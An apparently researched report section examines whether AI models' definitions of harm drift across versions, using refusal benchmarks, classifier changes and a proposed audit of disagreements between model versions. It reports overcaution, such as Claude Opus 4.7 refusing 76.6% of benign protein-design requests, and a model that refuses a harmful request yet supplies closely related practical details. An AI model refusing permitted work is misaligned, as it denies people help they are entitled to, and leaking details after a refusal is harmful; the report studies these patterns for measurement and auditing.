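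Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) give the example of "you are awful at this" in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, a plainer account of the same work. The remark might count as toxic in an online game, but it isn't hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group. They advise developers to compare a model's concept with the intended definition before labelling at scale, to try several wordings, and not to treat the model's confidence as a sign that it is using the right definition.

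The 34.8% figure may exaggerate how much the models resist new definitions, because it counts any disagreement with a human label as an error, and some human labels are wrong. The researchers found similar resistance on a dataset designed to reduce one known labelling bias, but no dataset is free of mistakes. The models tested, which include GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Llama 3, are well behind the best current models. Developers may also have built in some of this resistance deliberately, since a model that accepts any definition of harm is easier to misuse.

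### How a private definition could cause drift

Suppose the policy and the first labels put the boundary at 0.60 on the harmfulness scale, while the model's private definition puts it at 0.50. If each model learns from its predecessor's labels, the result depends on how the private definition affects each model. The table compares three invented cases.

| What each new model does | Boundary after 1 generation | After 2 | After 10 |
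|---|---|---|---|
| Moves a fifth of the way from the old boundary to 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Does the same, but the policy also pulls it a fifth of the way to 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Puts the boundary 0.02 below the old one | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

In the top row, the private definition is a fixed point on the scale, so drift slows as the boundary approaches it. In the middle row, rereading the policy stops the boundary halfway. In the bottom row, the private definition is a habit, such as calling a message harmful whenever the examples leave doubt, which produces the constant bias in the earlier examples.

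The three cases look almost the same after two generations. A developer could tell them apart sooner by training copies of one model on labels with boundaries at 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50. If the model's own definition has a fixed boundary, the model will shift less from the labels' boundary as that boundary gets closer to its own. The shift will stay the same if the model tends to move any boundary by a set amount.

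Casanova and colleagues' results show that a labeller's errors can persist after it has read the right definition, which all of these cases require. The results don't show which case is realistic, because the researchers changed prompts and never trained a successor on the labels. They also don't show that private definitions of harm are generally too broad.

### Unnecessary refusals across versions

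When a chat model refuses a harmless request, it usually treats the request as harmful. A rising rate of these unnecessary refusals, often called over-refusal, could therefore be a sign that the model's category of harmful requests is expanding.

The clearest rise comes from biology. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 141 requests for help with computational protein design, in 47 groups of three. The tasks in each group were similar, but the target varied from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous organism or a toxin. The researchers sent each request five times to three successive versions of Claude Opus.

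| Target of the request | Opus 4.5 refused | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use (highest risk) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, three answers changed from help to refusal and three changed from refusal to help. Between 4.6 and 4.7, 112 changed from help to refusal and one changed from refusal to help. The category of refused requests expanded, but this didn't improve results on the riskiest requests, because the earlier versions had already refused all of them.

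Refusal rates in other model families changed in different directions. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked models to do tasks such as judging offensiveness while posing as a member of a particular social group. On that task, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time, Llama 3 8B refused 23%, and later Llama 3 models almost never refused. Refusals also fell to nearly zero between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, but they rose from the first Gemma models to Gemma 2.

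The refusal rate also fell between two recent Claude models. In Anthropic's tests on harmless but sensitive requests, Fable 5 refused 0.59% on claude.ai and Fable 5.1 refused 0.34%. But Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused more legitimate requests than Sonnet 4.6 in cybersecurity-related coding tests, though it also refused malicious ones much more reliably.

In these results, refusals show no upward trend from version to version. They would tend to rise if training on AI labels steadily widened the harmful category. But the results can't rule out a bias in the training, because developers also change the category's boundary themselves, and those changes could hide its effect.

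### Why a refusal rate can change without drift

Developers may move a category's boundary on purpose. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to a less capable model. The company later rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained it on new data created from those rules. In the company's tests, biology requests sent to the other model fell by about 85%. Both changes were deliberate, but an outsider who saw only the refusals might have mistaken the launch for runaway expansion and the update for a sudden reversal.

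A new fact about the model can also justify a different boundary. The same answer about a software flaw may be more dangerous from a model that can turn the flaw into a working attack. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 has greater cyber abilities. This expansion isn't category drift, because people chose it and a new fact justifies it.

Refusals may also come from a filter outside the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) sent 7,664 test prompts to Claude Opus 5. A separate classifier blocked 794, and the model itself wrote 790 refusals. On a test of harmless requests that look harmful, the classifier accounted for 74% of refusals. Weidener and colleagues likewise attribute their results to Anthropic's whole service rather than the model's weights alone. The jump at Opus 4.7 could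 therefore come from a new filter, a new rule, different training or some combination.

Corrections before release can hide drift. Developers test for over-refusal and can retrain a model that refuses too much, so a model with a low refusal rate at release may have drifted toward refusal earlier. The correction matters for users, who get the corrected model, but it makes a stable refusal rate weak evidence of what the training loop would do without correction.

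Over-refusal tests also miss shifts among harmful requests. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives its model), Fable 5.1 refused none of Anthropic's harmless requests, but it responded safely to 94.7% of harmful ones, down from 96.9% for Fable 5. The drop could mean that the harmful category shrank slightly. However, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 often refused the explicit request but then gave practical details about something closely related, so the drop may overstate how far the boundary moved. With the website's system prompt, both models responded safely to 99.5% of harmful requests, so adding the prompt made more difference than changing the version.

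Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports that the model makes unjustified refusals 1.1 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.7 Flash. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the company had reported a change of −0.08% from the previous model. Readers can't add these changes up to see a trend because the company publishes only differences, revises its tests and warns that results from different documents aren't directly comparable.

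### An audit that could detect drift

A developer who has kept the older model can separate many of these causes by having both models judge the same cases under the same policy and system prompt, with any outside filter switched off or recorded separately. The figures in the following example are invented.

The developer keeps a fixed set of 1,000 borderline messages. The later model flags 80 that the earlier one passed, and passes 20 that the earlier one flagged. The share flagged has risen by 6 percentage points. McNemar's test, which compares two sets of yes-or-no answers to the same questions, uses only the cases that changed:

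(80 − 20)² / (80 + 20) = 36

If changes in either direction were equally likely, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and a value of 36 or more about twice in a billion. If the split had been 55 to 45, the value would have been 1, which could easily occur by chance. The developer should also run each model twice on the set, because a model that answers at random in close cases will sometimes give different answers to the same item.

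The test shows that the boundary moved but not whether it improved, so people judge the 100 changed cases without knowing which model flagged them. If they find 30 of the 80 newly flagged messages and 5 of the 20 dropped ones harmful, they would flag 35 of these cases, compared with 20 for the earlier model and 80 for the later one. The earlier model would then have flagged 15 too few and the later one 45 too many. The shift would have corrected a boundary that was too narrow, but then gone further than people's judgments support.

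Using another model to judge the changed cases would be cheaper but less reliable. Pan and colleagues audited their student models for explanations that had become more harmful than the original model's. With the correct labels, 72% of the cases the audit flagged were real, and it found 81% of all real cases. With labels predicted by a model, these figures fell to 58% and 69%.

People should also judge a sample of the other 900 messages, because both models may make the same mistake there. The judges' own concept of harm may have widened too, so some of the messages should be ones that an earlier panel labeled.

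Live traffic requires a separate comparison. If the share of messages flagged rises from 5% to 6%, for example, the developer also runs the earlier model on the new traffic.

| | Old traffic | New traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| Later model | not measured | 6.0% |

The earlier model's boundary hasn't changed, so the 0.4-point rise in its flag rate comes from the change in traffic. The remaining 0.6 points come from the later model's different boundary. Running the later model on the old traffic would supply the missing measurement and check this result. If it flagged 5.5% of that traffic, the change in boundary would account for 0.5 points on the old traffic and 0.6 on the new. Some of the change in traffic may be a response to the filter, but this comparison can't show that.

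To test whether the predecessor's labels caused the shift, the developer could train another successor in the same way, but with labels from people or from a fixed early model. If only the ordinary successor shifts, the predecessor's labels are the likely cause. Repeating the audit at every release would show whether the shifts grow. If the developer has recorded every deliberate correction between releases, shifts of 6, 6 and 6 points would suggest additive drift, while shifts of 3, 6 and 12 would suggest self-reinforcing drift.

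### What developers publish

Anthropic publishes part of the fixed-case comparison. Its September 2026 document gives overall refusal rates for five Claude models on the same harmless requests, but not the results for each request. The same net change of 60 cases could come from 80 changing one way and 20 the other, or from 60 changing one way and none the other. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* and the document for that model's successor each give only differences from the previous model.

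Anthropic has come close to running old and new models on the same live messages. It sampled cyber-related sessions from users of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, and compared how often the safeguards of several models would block them. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked far fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. Because a model chose the defensive sessions, the comparison lacks the independent human reference that the audit requires.

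Anthropic's figure for the biology update, a fall of about 85%, is a relative change, so readers can't tell from it what share of requests the classifier blocked before or after.

None of these documents includes human judgments of the cases on which two versions disagree, or a record of which model produced each training label. Outsiders can run the fixed-case test while both versions are available, as Weidener and colleagues did. They counted a request as refused if most of a model's five answers were refusals. By that count, Opus 4.7 refused 23 requests that Opus 4.6 did not, and there were no requests that only Opus 4.6 refused. Only Anthropic can say whether a new rule, a new filter or the training labels caused the 23 new refusals.
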